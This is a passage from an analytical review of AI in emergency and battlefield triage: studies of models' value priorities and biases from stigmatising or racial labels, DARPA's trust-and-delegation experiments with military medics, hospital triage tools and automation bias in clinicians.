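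Fine-tuning brought the models' preferences on drinking and dependents closer to people's. It also got the models to toss a coin, but in more than 60% of those cases the person had picked a patient. When the person had tossed a coin, the models failed to do so more than 75% of the time. Some of this mismatch was unavoidable, because the models had no way to tell whose answer they were predicting, and different people hesitate over different pairs of patients. But a hospital that wants a program to hand difficult cases to a person can't assume that fine-tuning will enable the program to identify them.

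### One label in a patient's record

Some patterns in models' choices are harder to justify than a weight on age or dependents, which is at least a recognisable priority. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes an experiment that Philip Jarrett and colleagues published in *npj Digital Medicine* as *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization*. They used records from emergency departments at Stanford and at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. Given neutral clinical information, three open-source models picked that patient at a rate well above chance.

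The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who would deteriorate. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department moved some high-risk patients down the queue in every model and at both hospitals. It switched the model's choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising descriptions did more harm than neutral ones in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

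These results are a good reason to test any triage model before using it, but they don't show how much of the effect is prejudice. Some of the paired descriptions differ in fact as well as tone. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describe patients in different medical situations. The design also counts a detail as harmful whenever it lowers the priority of a patient who later deteriorated. If frequent visitors were less likely to deteriorate than other patients with the same symptoms and vital signs, even a perfectly calibrated model would make some of these switches. Settling this would require comparing real frequent visitors with other patients who looked equally ill.

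Race, language and insurance status caused no consistent harmful shifts in this study, but a different experiment found a consistent effect of race. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports on *Disparity Laundering*, by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang, who tested teams of language models that discuss a case before deciding. They combined five models with four ways of organising the discussion, and used 120 real emergency visits. Each visit appeared in several versions that differed only in a word such as "White" or "Black", which one version omitted. The teams rated the version describing a Black patient as more urgent than the version that didn't mention race in 57 of 60 runs, and as equally urgent in the other three.

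The two findings are compatible because Jarrett and colleagues looked for details that pushed a high-risk patient down the queue, and a word that makes a patient seem more urgent would not do that. Such a word could still harm other patients by moving them down the queue. *Disparity Laundering* also found that a group of models can pass checks on its members' accuracy and group averages while treating otherwise identical patients differently. Auditors therefore need to test the whole system with matched pairs of patients. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) proposes changing sex and race together in such tests, since a model might treat Black women differently in ways that separate tests for sex and race would miss.

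### Telling a value from a bias

Doctors who disagree with GPT-5.2 about autonomy can recognise its recommendation as one that a colleague might make, but nobody argues that patients should wait longer because they have come to hospital often. A hospital can separate these cases by asking what reason it could give to the patient who loses out. The reason might be a value, such as putting safety before freedom, which the hospital must be willing to argue for in public, or a prediction, such as a lower risk of getting worse, which needs evidence.

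| Pattern in a model's choices | Defence as a value | Defence as a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Holding a psychiatric patient who wants to leave | Safety can matter more than freedom in an emergency | The patient is likely to come to harm if discharged |
| Ignoring dependents | Every patient's life counts equally | None needed |
| Lower priority for frequent visitors | None that a hospital would state openly | Works only if they deteriorate less often than patients who look equally ill |
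| Greater urgency for Black patients | Could be a deliberate correction for past under-treatment | Works only if their risk is higher at the same level of apparent illness |
| Different priority for the same fact in different words | None | None |

The entry on Black patients is the most difficult. Some people would defend such a correction, though discrimination law might forbid it. But nobody at a hospital chose this one as a policy, and staff who don't know about it can't decide whether it is the right size or applies to the right patients.

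The last row is the clearest sign of bias, or at least of error. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 patient characteristics, each described once positively and once negatively. Certain words tended to change the models' estimates of how ill a patient was, whether the description was positive or negative. When both descriptions change the estimate, the model is reacting to the topic rather than to the information recorded about it.

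Good average agreement with experts can hide both kinds of problem. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) had five models compare the blood sugar records of simulated diabetes patients. Newer models agreed more closely with an index based on clinicians' judgements, but in some cases still weighed slightly low and slightly high blood sugar differently from the index. That difference may be defensible, but the correlation alone would not reveal it.

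### One model in many hospitals

Even a model with entirely defensible priorities reduces the variety of advice patients receive when many hospitals adopt it. Suppose doctors split 18 to 7 on a dilemma and patients see doctors chosen at random. About 72 in every 100 patients will get the majority's recommendation and 28 will get the other. A patient who consults three doctors has a 37% chance of hearing only the majority view (0.72 × 0.72 × 0.72) and a 63% chance of hearing the minority view at least once. With a consistent model, all 100 patients get the same recommendation, and they will get it again at any other hospital that uses the model.

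One argument for uniformity is that two patients with the same condition and the same wishes should get the same advice, whereas at present the advice depends on which doctor is on duty. A single model is also easier to audit than thousands of doctors, and a correction to it applies everywhere it is used. Disagreement among clinicians isn't always valuable, since some of it comes from tiredness, habit or prejudice.

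But uniformity makes each mistake more serious. A patient whom one triage nurse takes less seriously for visiting often may meet a different nurse next time, but a model with the same bias, used across a region, would treat that patient the same way at every hospital, and no differences between hospitals would alert anyone to the problem. An update can also change the advice in every hospital at once. Moving from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have changed the advice on six of ValuePrism's 50 dilemmas. People with minority values also lose the chance of finding a doctor who shares those values.

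Hospitals could use several models instead. In the ValuePrism paper, Chandak and colleagues found that value profiles varied about as much among models as among doctors, with no significant difference. But the models' decisions were more alike. Pairs of models agreed on 60% to 92% of the dilemmas, while pairs of doctors agreed on 38% to 82%. A panel of models would therefore offer less variety in its decisions than the models' profiles suggest, and someone would still have to choose the models and decide how to count their votes.

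A model could restore the variety in doctors' decisions by choosing at random in the same proportions as they do, but patients would then be treated differently for no good reason. When a decision concerns only the patient's own care, it is better to tell the patient that doctors disagree and ask what matters to them. That doesn't work when two patients need the same bed, because each can reasonably want it. Hospitals then need a common rule, and a model that decides uniformly is an advantage if it follows one they have deliberately chosen.

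### Collecting decisions across countries

Comparing models with 25 doctors, mostly from US academic hospitals, can't show whether the models' priorities suit patients elsewhere. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) uses triage to argue for an international effort to collect the missing data. Its main component, a Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record what lay people and professionals decide in many clinical settings, and what they think people should decide.

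According to Harvard Magazine, the project plans to test models in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States, documenting how well they match each community's decisions and whether developers can adjust them to fit local values better. Mount Sinai likewise describes measuring both a model's default behaviour and its capacity for alignment. Both measurements are necessary because a model that suits Boston by default might be impossible to adapt to a village in Bihar, and one that suits neither might adapt easily to both. Kohane's Alignment Compliance Index was an early attempt to measure capacity for alignment.

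Recording what people think should happen, as well as what they do, will be especially important in poorer places. A rural doctor who doesn't send an 80-year-old to intensive care may believe that younger patients should come first, or may have no ambulance. A model trained only on the doctor's decisions would learn to give older patients lower priority in either case, and would keep doing so even after the doctor got access to an ambulance.

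## Experiments on whether shared priorities raise trust and delegation

Measuring a medic's priorities and steering a machine to match them takes a lot of work. The In the Moment researchers think it is worthwhile because they expect people to trust a machine more, and delegate decisions to it more readily, when it shares their priorities. They could easily be wrong, because a medic might care much more about whether the machine can recognise internal bleeding, or might refuse to let any machine choose between casualties.

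### The common design

Most of the experiments follow a plan that DARPA (2022) described when it announced the programme:

1. Participants answer probes, from which researchers work out their attribute profiles.
2. Participants review the triage decisions of several anonymous decision-makers. The aligned machine has a target close to the participant's own profile, and the baseline machine has no target. Some experiments add a misaligned machine, whose target is far from the participant's profile.
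3. Participants rate how much they trust each decision-maker, and say which one they would delegate to.
4. Researchers test whether decision-makers with higher alignment scores get higher ratings and more of the choices.

Participants don't know which decision-makers are machines, and DARPA's plan included a human triage professional as a control. In SoarTech's experiments, participants saw only the decisions, without any explanation. Cohn and colleagues argue that differences in trust can be attributed to alignment, because everyone judged unlabelled decision-makers on the same scenarios. Hiding the labels keeps people's general feelings about AI out of the ratings. But a machine with an extreme target may make choices that almost every medic dislikes, and its low ratings would then be weak evidence of how well it matches any one person.

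### No link, then a partial one

SoarTech first tested whether shared priorities raise trust in its 32-person dry run, which used written and virtual-reality scenarios and machines with 14 to 16 targets. Neither alignment on lives saved nor alignment on quality of life significantly predicted trust. The team attributed this to too few probes and unclear scenarios.

A sample of 32 could also have missed a real effect. If the true correlation between alignment and trust is 0.22, as a later study found, a study of 32 people giving one rating each would detect it only about 23% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 160 people. Collecting several ratings from each person raises the chance of detection, but the dry run is still only weak evidence against a link between alignment and trust.

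In the next experiment, SoarTech used shorter, clearer scenarios and showed participants the options each decision-maker had rejected. This time alignment predicted both trust and delegation for lives saved, but the results for quality of life were still weak and inconsistent. When the team rescored the same experiment with its calibrated method, alignment predicted trust and delegation for both attributes.

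The finding for quality of life is the less secure of the two because the team developed the new method after seeing the original results. Two attributes and two outcomes (trust and delegation) make four tests, and a second scoring method makes eight. If alignment had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level would be

- 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% for four tests
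- 1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34% for eight tests

These tests overlap, which lowers the risk, but the count leaves out any other method the team might have tried if this one had failed. Calibrated scoring does correct a real fault, the reliance on experts' guesses. The finding for lives saved came before the rescoring and doesn't depend on it.

Kitware, which builds decision-makers for the programme, writes that the first phase showed increased trust and willingness to delegate. SoarTech's experiments support this for lives saved, but only tentatively for quality of life.

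Research on a wider set of attributes began with a short conference paper by Summerville, Marti and colleagues (2025), *A Proof-of-Concept Validation of Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes for Trustworthy AI*. A journal paper, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, followed online in October 2025. In its first study, alignment between decision-makers predicted trust across six attributes in a mass-casualty scenario. Its second study used more realistic medical details and added two types of decision-making algorithm. Alignment again predicted trust, and also predicted willingness to use the AI. Two studies with more attributes are more persuasive evidence of the link than a rescoring of one experiment.

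### Military medics and the 85% result

In a later study, McVay and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team examined merit focus, affiliation focus, personal safety, and whether to search or stay. They analysed data from 64 of their 75 military recruits. They chose the targets that best and least matched each participant's profile, and participants then rated an aligned, a baseline and a misaligned machine.

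Alignment predicted trust when the machines had a target for one attribute (a correlation of 0.22, from 189 ratings) and when they had targets for several (0.23, from 256 ratings). Both correlations were statistically significant but small. A correlation of 0.22 means that alignment accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust ratings (0.22 squared is 0.048). If alignment and trust both follow bell curves, the better-aligned machine in a random pair of ratings gets the higher trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

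The delegation results look much stronger. When participants had to delegate to either the aligned or the baseline machine, they chose the aligned one 85% of the time. Each additional unit of alignment multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.75, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%.

Alignment can correlate only weakly with ratings even when most people prefer the aligned machine, because people use rating scales differently. Suppose four medics each rate an aligned and a baseline machine from 1 to 5. With the aligned machine's rating first, their ratings are 2 and 1, 3 and 2, 4 and 3, and 5 and 4. All four prefer the aligned machine, but the correlation between alignment and rating is only 0.41, because some medics rate both machines lower than others do. Asking each medic to choose between the machines removes these differences. It also hides how strong the preference is, since a medic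 who slightly prefers the aligned machine counts the same as one who would never use the baseline.

Noisy measurement also shrinks correlations. The standard correction is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of alignment score × reliability of trust rating)

If the two reliabilities were 0.4 and 0.7 (invented figures), a true correlation of 0.4 would appear as 0.21. The underlying correlation could therefore be much stronger than the one McVay and colleagues observed. But a commander choosing a machine for a medic would have only the noisy score, so the observed correlation is a better guide to how useful the score would be in practice. It may even overstate that usefulness, because the study deliberately included very good and very bad matches. A commander choosing among machines that all suit the medic fairly well would learn less from their scores.

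The result exactly meets DARPA's target for the second phase. The 64 participants made four choices each, for a total of 256. The margin of error is about 4 percentage points if all the choices are independent, and about 9 if each person's four choices always went the same way. The true rate could therefore be several points below the target. The result also depends somewhat on leaving 11 people out of the analysis. If they had been included and had chosen at random, the overall figure would have been 80%.

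A more basic problem is that beating the baseline doesn't show that the match has to be personal. Suppose most medics agree about merit and personal safety, and an unsteered language model makes unusual choices on both. A machine steered to each individual medic would then beat the baseline easily, but so would one steered to the average medic. The result would seem to support personal matching, even though one setting for everybody might have worked just as well. Adding a machine steered to the group's average profile would settle this. The answer matters because a single setting is much cheaper and easier to check than thousands of personal ones.

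Other research groups also need to repeat the study. A separate contractor ran the evaluation, but researchers from Raytheon BBN and Kitware, whose own work the study tested, helped write up the results.

### Civilians, agreement and explanations

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) tested a simpler kind of alignment on 263 people without medical training. Of these, 218 came from Reddit and 45 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

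Each participant made four triage choices. After each one, they saw an artificial decision-maker's choice in a similar case. For instance, if the first case involved a child whose quality of life would improve with treatment, so did the second, but the child's sex and injury were different. The decision-maker scored 1 for alignment if it made the same choice as the participant and 0 if it made the opposite one. One group could click a button to see an explanation of the decision-maker's choice, another saw the explanation automatically, and a third got none.

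In the group with the button, agreement multiplied the odds of a higher trust rating by 1.87. For example, if half the participants would rate a machine that disagreed with them 4 or higher, about 65% would rate one that agreed with them 4 or higher. The simple correlations were 0.15 for the Reddit sample and 0.22 for the Mechanical Turk sample, close to those for the military medics.

Part of this link may come from the survey itself. Participants rated how far they agreed with statements about the decision-maker's trustworthiness and about whether its approach matched their own. Someone who has just seen a machine make the same choice they did will naturally agree that its approach is similar, whether or not they trust it.

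Smith and colleagues also conclude that explanations helped mainly the people who already agreed with the machine. Their own estimates don't support this. Combining the coefficients from their model gives the odds of higher trust in each situation, relative to a machine that disagreed and had its explanation behind a button:

| | Machine disagreed | Machine agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation behind a button | 1.00 | 1.87 |
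| Explanation shown | 0.94 | 1.86 |
| No explanation | 0.64 | 1.68 |

Showing an explanation rather than none raised the odds by about 48% when people disagreed with the machine (0.94 against 0.64) and by about 11% when they agreed (1.86 against 1.68). But only the effect of agreement was statistically significant. The differences between the three groups could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that explanations helped anyone, or that they helped more when people disagreed with the machine.

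### The British trials

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) repeated the approach with DARPA's methods and equipment at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the trials covered merit focus, affiliation focus, quality of life and number of lives saved. Researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. Next, an AI played a lead medic whose priorities either matched the participant's or did not, and participants decided whether they trusted that medic enough to delegate. Participants learned only after the exercise that the medic was an AI.

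Dstl's March 2026 account of the trials gives no results, and Langford reported in the *UK Defence Journal* that analysis was continuing. The trials could help show whether the American findings hold in another country's forces. But because they use the same tools, they would probably repeat any fault in how those tools measure attributes.

### When people can choose neither

The 85% figure comes from choices between two machines. Medics who distrusted both still had to pick one, so the results don't distinguish participants who would gladly delegate from those who would rather make every decision themselves.

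An experiment outside medicine shows how much an extra option can matter. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain for *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* and measured their values with a questionnaire. Participants compared three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation. One advisor recommended the option the participant's values favoured, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared about less. The third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

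Participants then considered new tasks, including apologising to someone, screening job applicants and moderating an online forum. They could choose one of three advisors or none. For the same six tasks, they chose none 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act for them. Those who did choose an advisor to act for them showed no reliable preference among the three.

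If military medics refused both machines at that rate, and the rest of their choices split as they did for McVay and colleagues, they would choose the aligned machine about 53% of the time, the baseline 9%, and neither 38%. These figures are only illustrative, because a medic with forty casualties has a much stronger reason to accept help than someone writing an apology. McVay and colleagues list "emergency back-up or force multiplier" among the possible uses, and in either role, a patient may go untreated for an hour without the machine. A forced choice is a reasonable way to find out which machine to send in that situation, but it can't show whether medics would want to send one, which is the harder part of what DARPA hopes to learn.

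Strong values may also make people less willing to accept help. In an exploratory analysis, Park and colleagues divided participants into thirds by how strongly they favoured one value over its rival. The top third refused 41% of the time to let any advisor draft a message, compared with 16% for the bottom third. The pattern was not statistically significant for letting an advisor act. If medics are similar, those with the clearest profiles might be among the most reluctant to delegate, even though they should be the easiest to match.

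People also seem to care about an adviser's reasons. When choosing whom to ask for advice, participants most often picked the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite of their preferred decision (40% of choices, against 31% for the adviser that matched on both). They may have wanted to hear a new argument that appealed to their values. However, Park and colleagues inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some participants may already have favoured the option classed as opposite. Either way, the machine a person would choose for advice may not be the one they would choose to act alone.

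Stated preferences also have limits. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites some studies in which trust was a main driver of delegation and others in which reported trust and actual reliance diverged. Participants in the triage experiments gave up nothing when they named a delegate, because no real patient depended on their answer.

### When people know it is a machine

Hiding the machines' identity helps isolate the effect of alignment, but medics in the field will know what they are delegating to. Smith and colleagues review evidence that this knowledge matters, but the studies differ on whether people prefer humans or machines. Bigman and Gray found in 2018 that people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions in medicine, the military, law and driving, partly because machines lack feelings. Candrian and Scherer found in 2022 that people were more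 willing to delegate to an AI than to a person, because an AI seemed less likely to act in its own interests. Patients may have a clearer preference. *Who is more trustworthy?*, a study of trust in AI and human triage doctors, cites many studies in which patients preferred human care.

If participants knew which decision-makers were machines, they might trust every machine less by the same amount. The aligned machine would then still beat the baseline, but fewer people would delegate to either. Alternatively, alignment might matter less, because a medic who thinks a machine can't really care about fairness may not be impressed when its choices look fair. The existing experiments can't distinguish these possibilities. A simple test would be to tell half of the participants beforehand which decision-makers are machines, which would show how much the label matters. Including the human professional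 from DARPA's original plan would also show whether an aligned machine can compete with a human colleague.

### Agreement is not trustworthiness

Medics' trust in machines that decide as they do wouldn't show that the machines deserve it, even if larger studies confirmed these findings and the trust persisted when medics knew they were dealing with machines. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish between trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. In the Moment's experiments measure trust and stated choices, but not whether the chosen machine decides well.

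Clinicians seem to trust an AI more when it agrees with them. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, one participant explained their trust by saying, "Everything fits with my own clinical judgment from what I've seen." Agreement can be a sensible test of accuracy, as an example with invented figures shows. A medic judges whether each casualty is bleeding internally and is right 80% of the time. An accurate machine is right 90% of the time and errs independently of the medic. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases.

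| Machine | Correct | Agrees with the medic |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, with independent errors | 90% | 74% |
| Less accurate, with independent errors | 60% | 56% |
| Copy of the medic | 80% | 100% |

A medic who judges machines by how often they agree with the medic would rightly prefer the accurate machine to the less accurate one. But they would prefer the copy to both, and would lose the chance to correct half the mistakes. Agreement is also misleading on cases the medic usually gets wrong. If the medic were right only 40% of the time, the accurate machine would agree with them in 42% of cases and the less accurate one in 48%.

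Physicians can trust an AI that is wrong. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) counts a case as over-reliance when a physician ranked an AI highest for reliance and its answer was incorrect. It reports a rate of 23.9% for an AI agent based on OpenAI's o3 model.

In the Moment's researchers can reply that their programme is about values, not facts. It concerns decisions on which trusted experts disagree, so a machine that copies a medic's priorities is not copying an error. McVay and colleagues describe the aim as "AI beyond competence", which implies that a machine should be medically competent before anyone aligns it. DARPA also wants trust to be warranted, rather than treating it as good in itself. Turek proposes the alignment score to establish appropriate trust, and DARPA's *When should machines decide?* (2024) describes the goal as AI that people are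 willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so".

The reply holds when the facts are settled, as in a written probe. In a real emergency, a medic sees only the choice and has to guess whether facts or values produced it. In the three-casualty example, suppose a surgeon and a machine both prioritise saving the most lives, but only the machine correctly estimates that surgery would raise A's chance of survival to 75%, not 50%. The surgeon would operate on B and C, so when the machine chooses A, the surgeon may conclude that it has the wrong values. The surgeon would trust a less accurate machine that favoured B and C.

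Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that personalisation may amplify a medic's biases, for instance by giving patients with severe disabilities lower priority when the medic cares strongly about quality of life. A medic with that bias would probably trust the resulting machine more. Cohn and colleagues propose keeping personalisation within the limits of medical doctrine and ethics, so that it complements the standard rules rather than overriding them. This would prevent the worst cases, but the machine's decisions would then differ by design from some medics' preferences. The experiments haven't tested how much this would reduce trust.

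Researchers could directly compare how agreement and competence affect trust by giving medics two machines. One would share their priorities but sometimes misjudge injuries, while the other would judge injuries well but have somewhat different priorities. The medics would then learn how the simulated patients fared. If they moved to the more competent machine after seeing a few avoidable deaths, their trust would be responding to performance as well as agreement. Smith and colleagues propose similar studies that follow people through repeated use of an aligned AI, including after it makes mistakes.

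## How clinicians and patients respond to AI triage in practice

Unlike the medics in those experiments, triage nurses in hospitals know that the advice comes from a program and have real patients in front of them. Hospital tools also do a different job, predicting how ill a patient is or will become, and nobody has matched them to an individual nurse's priorities. Evidence about these tools shows how people rely on machine advice, but not whether they would rely on it more if it reflected their own values.

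### From patient data to a triage level

One well-studied tool supports triage nurses in three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works:

1. The nurse records the usual arrival details: age, sex, means of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems.
2. A model tailored to that hospital estimates three probabilities: that the patient will need critical care (meaning intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, or admission.
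3. A high enough probability of critical care or emergency surgery produces a recommendation of level 1 or 2. For everyone else, the probability of admission determines whether the tool recommends level 3, 4 or 5.
4. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommended level and a plain-language explanation of what influenced it.
5. The nurse marks whether they agree, then assigns a level, which can differ from the recommendation.

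None of the three predictions covers severe pain, which can justify level 2 under the Emergency Severity Index. A patient in severe pain from a kidney stone will usually need neither intensive care nor emergency surgery, so the predictions alone would rarely place them at level 2. A nurse who moves this patient up to that level may be applying the index correctly, but the computer will record a disagreement.

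### Results in three departments

R. Andrew Taylor and colleagues evaluated the tool in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (2025). They compared the 180 days before each department adopted it with the 180 days after, a total of 174,648 visits. The departments started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Figures from Levin and colleagues show how the levels changed:

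| Triage level | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Nurses identified more of the patients who later died in hospital or needed intensive care, even though the top two triage levels shrank, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study. This suggests better sorting and not just greater caution, since a department can always catch more critically ill patients by assigning level 2 more freely.

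Patients also moved through the departments faster. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and Levin and colleagues attribute 15.6 minutes of that to the tool after adjusting for other differences. According to the news report, high-acuity patients waited over two hours less before going to critical care. The departments handled 9.6% more visits without adding staff or space.

The main weakness is the before-and-after design. For a department that started in May, the study would compare mostly winter and spring with summer and autumn, and all three departments were operating during or soon after the pandemic. Staggering the start dates helps, but a comparison with departments that didn't adopt the tool would be more convincing. Taylor and colleagues also didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department, so the study can't show whether fewer came to harm.

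Independent researchers should repeat the evaluation because some of the people who studied the tool have commercial ties. A companion study, *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), lists three of its seven authors as affiliated with the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter.

Hospitals may adopt such tools without waiting for better evidence about patient outcomes, because treating more people can raise their margins even if care does not improve. Levin and colleagues estimate that the extra visits raised the three departments' operating margin by $12.6 million if most costs are fixed, or by $0.9 million if every visit costs the same.

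### What a high AUC leaves open

Researchers usually judge triage models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who became critically ill than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology. Four of them tested predictions of critical illness or deterioration in adult emergency patients, and their pooled AUC was 0.874. The studies varied so much that the AUC in a similar study elsewhere could fall anywhere from 0.803 to 0.922. In four studies that allowed a direct comparison, AI-assisted models beat the alternative by 0.065 to 0.120.

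The AUC doesn't measure how many critical patients an alarm would catch or miss, or how many false alarms it would produce. Suppose a model assigns risks of 30% and 8% to two patients who become critically ill, and 20%, 5% and 2% to three who don't. It ranks the critical patient higher in five of the six possible pairs of one critical and one non-critical patient, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. An alarm set at 10% would catch one critical patient, miss the other and produce one false alarm.

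If every risk were divided by ten, the order would be the same and the AUC would still be 0.83, but the highest risk would be only 3% and the alarm would never sound. A triage tool therefore needs accurate probabilities and a sensible threshold as well as a good ranking. Ashour found that many studies reported these poorly or had not tested their models at other hospitals.

Ashour also modelled the effects of AI-assisted triage under assumed thresholds and rates of illness. Per 10,000 visits, it would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases and wrongly escalate 45 to 120 more patients. If the two low figures belong together, and the two high figures do too, that is three or four extra false escalations for each additional critical case caught. This trade-off is worthwhile if a miss is nine times worse than a false alarm, but not if it is three times worse. These are projections, and the tool that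 Taylor and colleagues studied instead moved patients out of the top triage levels overall.

Even a well-chosen threshold helps patients only if nurses act on the advice, treatment starts sooner, and earlier treatment improves outcomes. Kellogg Insight's *AI takes on triage* describes research by Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem, who argue that accuracy isn't the right aim when the task is to order a queue. They compared two algorithms that used chest X-rays, one that diagnosed patients before ranking them and one that ranked them directly. Ranking directly reduced the total cost of waiting because the researchers had built that algorithm to avoid making the wrong patient wait.

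Models can be more accurate than nurses at a narrow prediction, such as whether a patient will be admitted. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, which covered 46,912 visits, nurses were correct in 81.6% and a model in 85.4%. Combining the two was no more accurate than using the model alone. But triage involves more than predicting admission. *Unravelling emergency department triage in everyday practice*, based on observing three Danish departments, describes triage as something staff negotiate as circumstances change, which a test of one-off classifications only partly captures.

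### What people say their trust depends on

In *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 professionals and 12 patients in Swedish primary care who all had experience with the same app. Patients describe their symptoms in an automated chat. The app then sends a professional a report on the symptoms, their urgency and possible diagnoses, and the professional decides what to do.

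Interviewees doubted the app partly because they doubted what patients typed into it. Some patients don't know which details matter, and others exaggerate to get an appointment. One patient, worried that the app would only offer a web page of sleep advice, said that "it's easy to think that you have to exaggerate your problems". This is unfair to honest patients, who will get lower priority than equally ill patients who exaggerate, however good the model is.

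Trust also depended on how well the app's reasoning fitted clinical expertise. Patients and clinicians thought its standard questions worked for simple complaints but missed context. One patient imagined a system that went through the causes of nausea but overlooked the word "pregnant". A psychologist wanted to choose the right moment to ask about suicide instead of leaving the question to a program.

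People trusted the app because they expected professionals to supervise it. Many patients saw no need to question its output, since they trusted the health service that used it. But some professionals said they read the reports mainly out of respect for the patient. One patient warned that a patient who feels sure the doctor has read the answers won't repeat them, and then neither will know that something is missing.

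These patients were volunteers. After their cases closed, 71 left contact details and 12 took part, so people with strong opinions may be over-represented. But some of the professionals' concerns also appear in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues, 2026). The 22 health professionals interviewed for that study said they would trust AI if it had been tested locally, their institution endorsed it, its workings were transparent and it was clear who was accountable.

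Accountability also worried nurses at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, which uses a different triage tool called KATE. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that managers worked with the nurses' union to reassure staff that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool. Early on, a nurse rejected KATE's assessment and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. According to a senior manager, this won the nurses over. But one case is weak evidence of how often the tool is right, and nurses may never learn when they were wrong to accept its advice.

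Patients' trust in triage depends on more than accuracy. *Who is more trustworthy?* reports four online experiments in which people saw screenshots of a triage conversation with either an AI or a human doctor. They trusted the human doctor more, partly because the doctor felt psychologically closer. A human-like AI felt as close as the doctor for less sensitive health problems, but not for sensitive ones. When AI adoption was high, people still trusted the doctor more, but by a smaller margin.

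Participants were judging screenshots, not seeking care for themselves, so the experiments provide little evidence about what a worried patient would do. They also suggest that designing for trust carries a risk, because giving an AI a more human manner can make patients feel closer to it without improving its advice.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows the advice is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the related danger of overlooking a problem because the system did not flag it. People can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. They may distrust algorithms in general, or have seen so many false alarms that they ignore the real ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, puts the typical rate of adopting advice at only around 30%.

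The most informative recent experiment on wrong advice is in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, using descriptions based on real cases. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them. Each condition has its own standard treatment.

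Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, the model was usually wrong about at least one condition. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all the model's predictions. For the others, the screen replaced the wrong predictions with a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers also hid some correct predictions, about 11% of all those withheld, to imitate an imperfect filter.

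These are the results for the affected conditions:

| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Wrong advice made clinicians err on about one in five of the decisions they would otherwise have got right. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain some of the decline. But tiredness would not easily explain why clinicians gave many more unneeded treatments when they saw the wrong predictions but not when those predictions were hidden.

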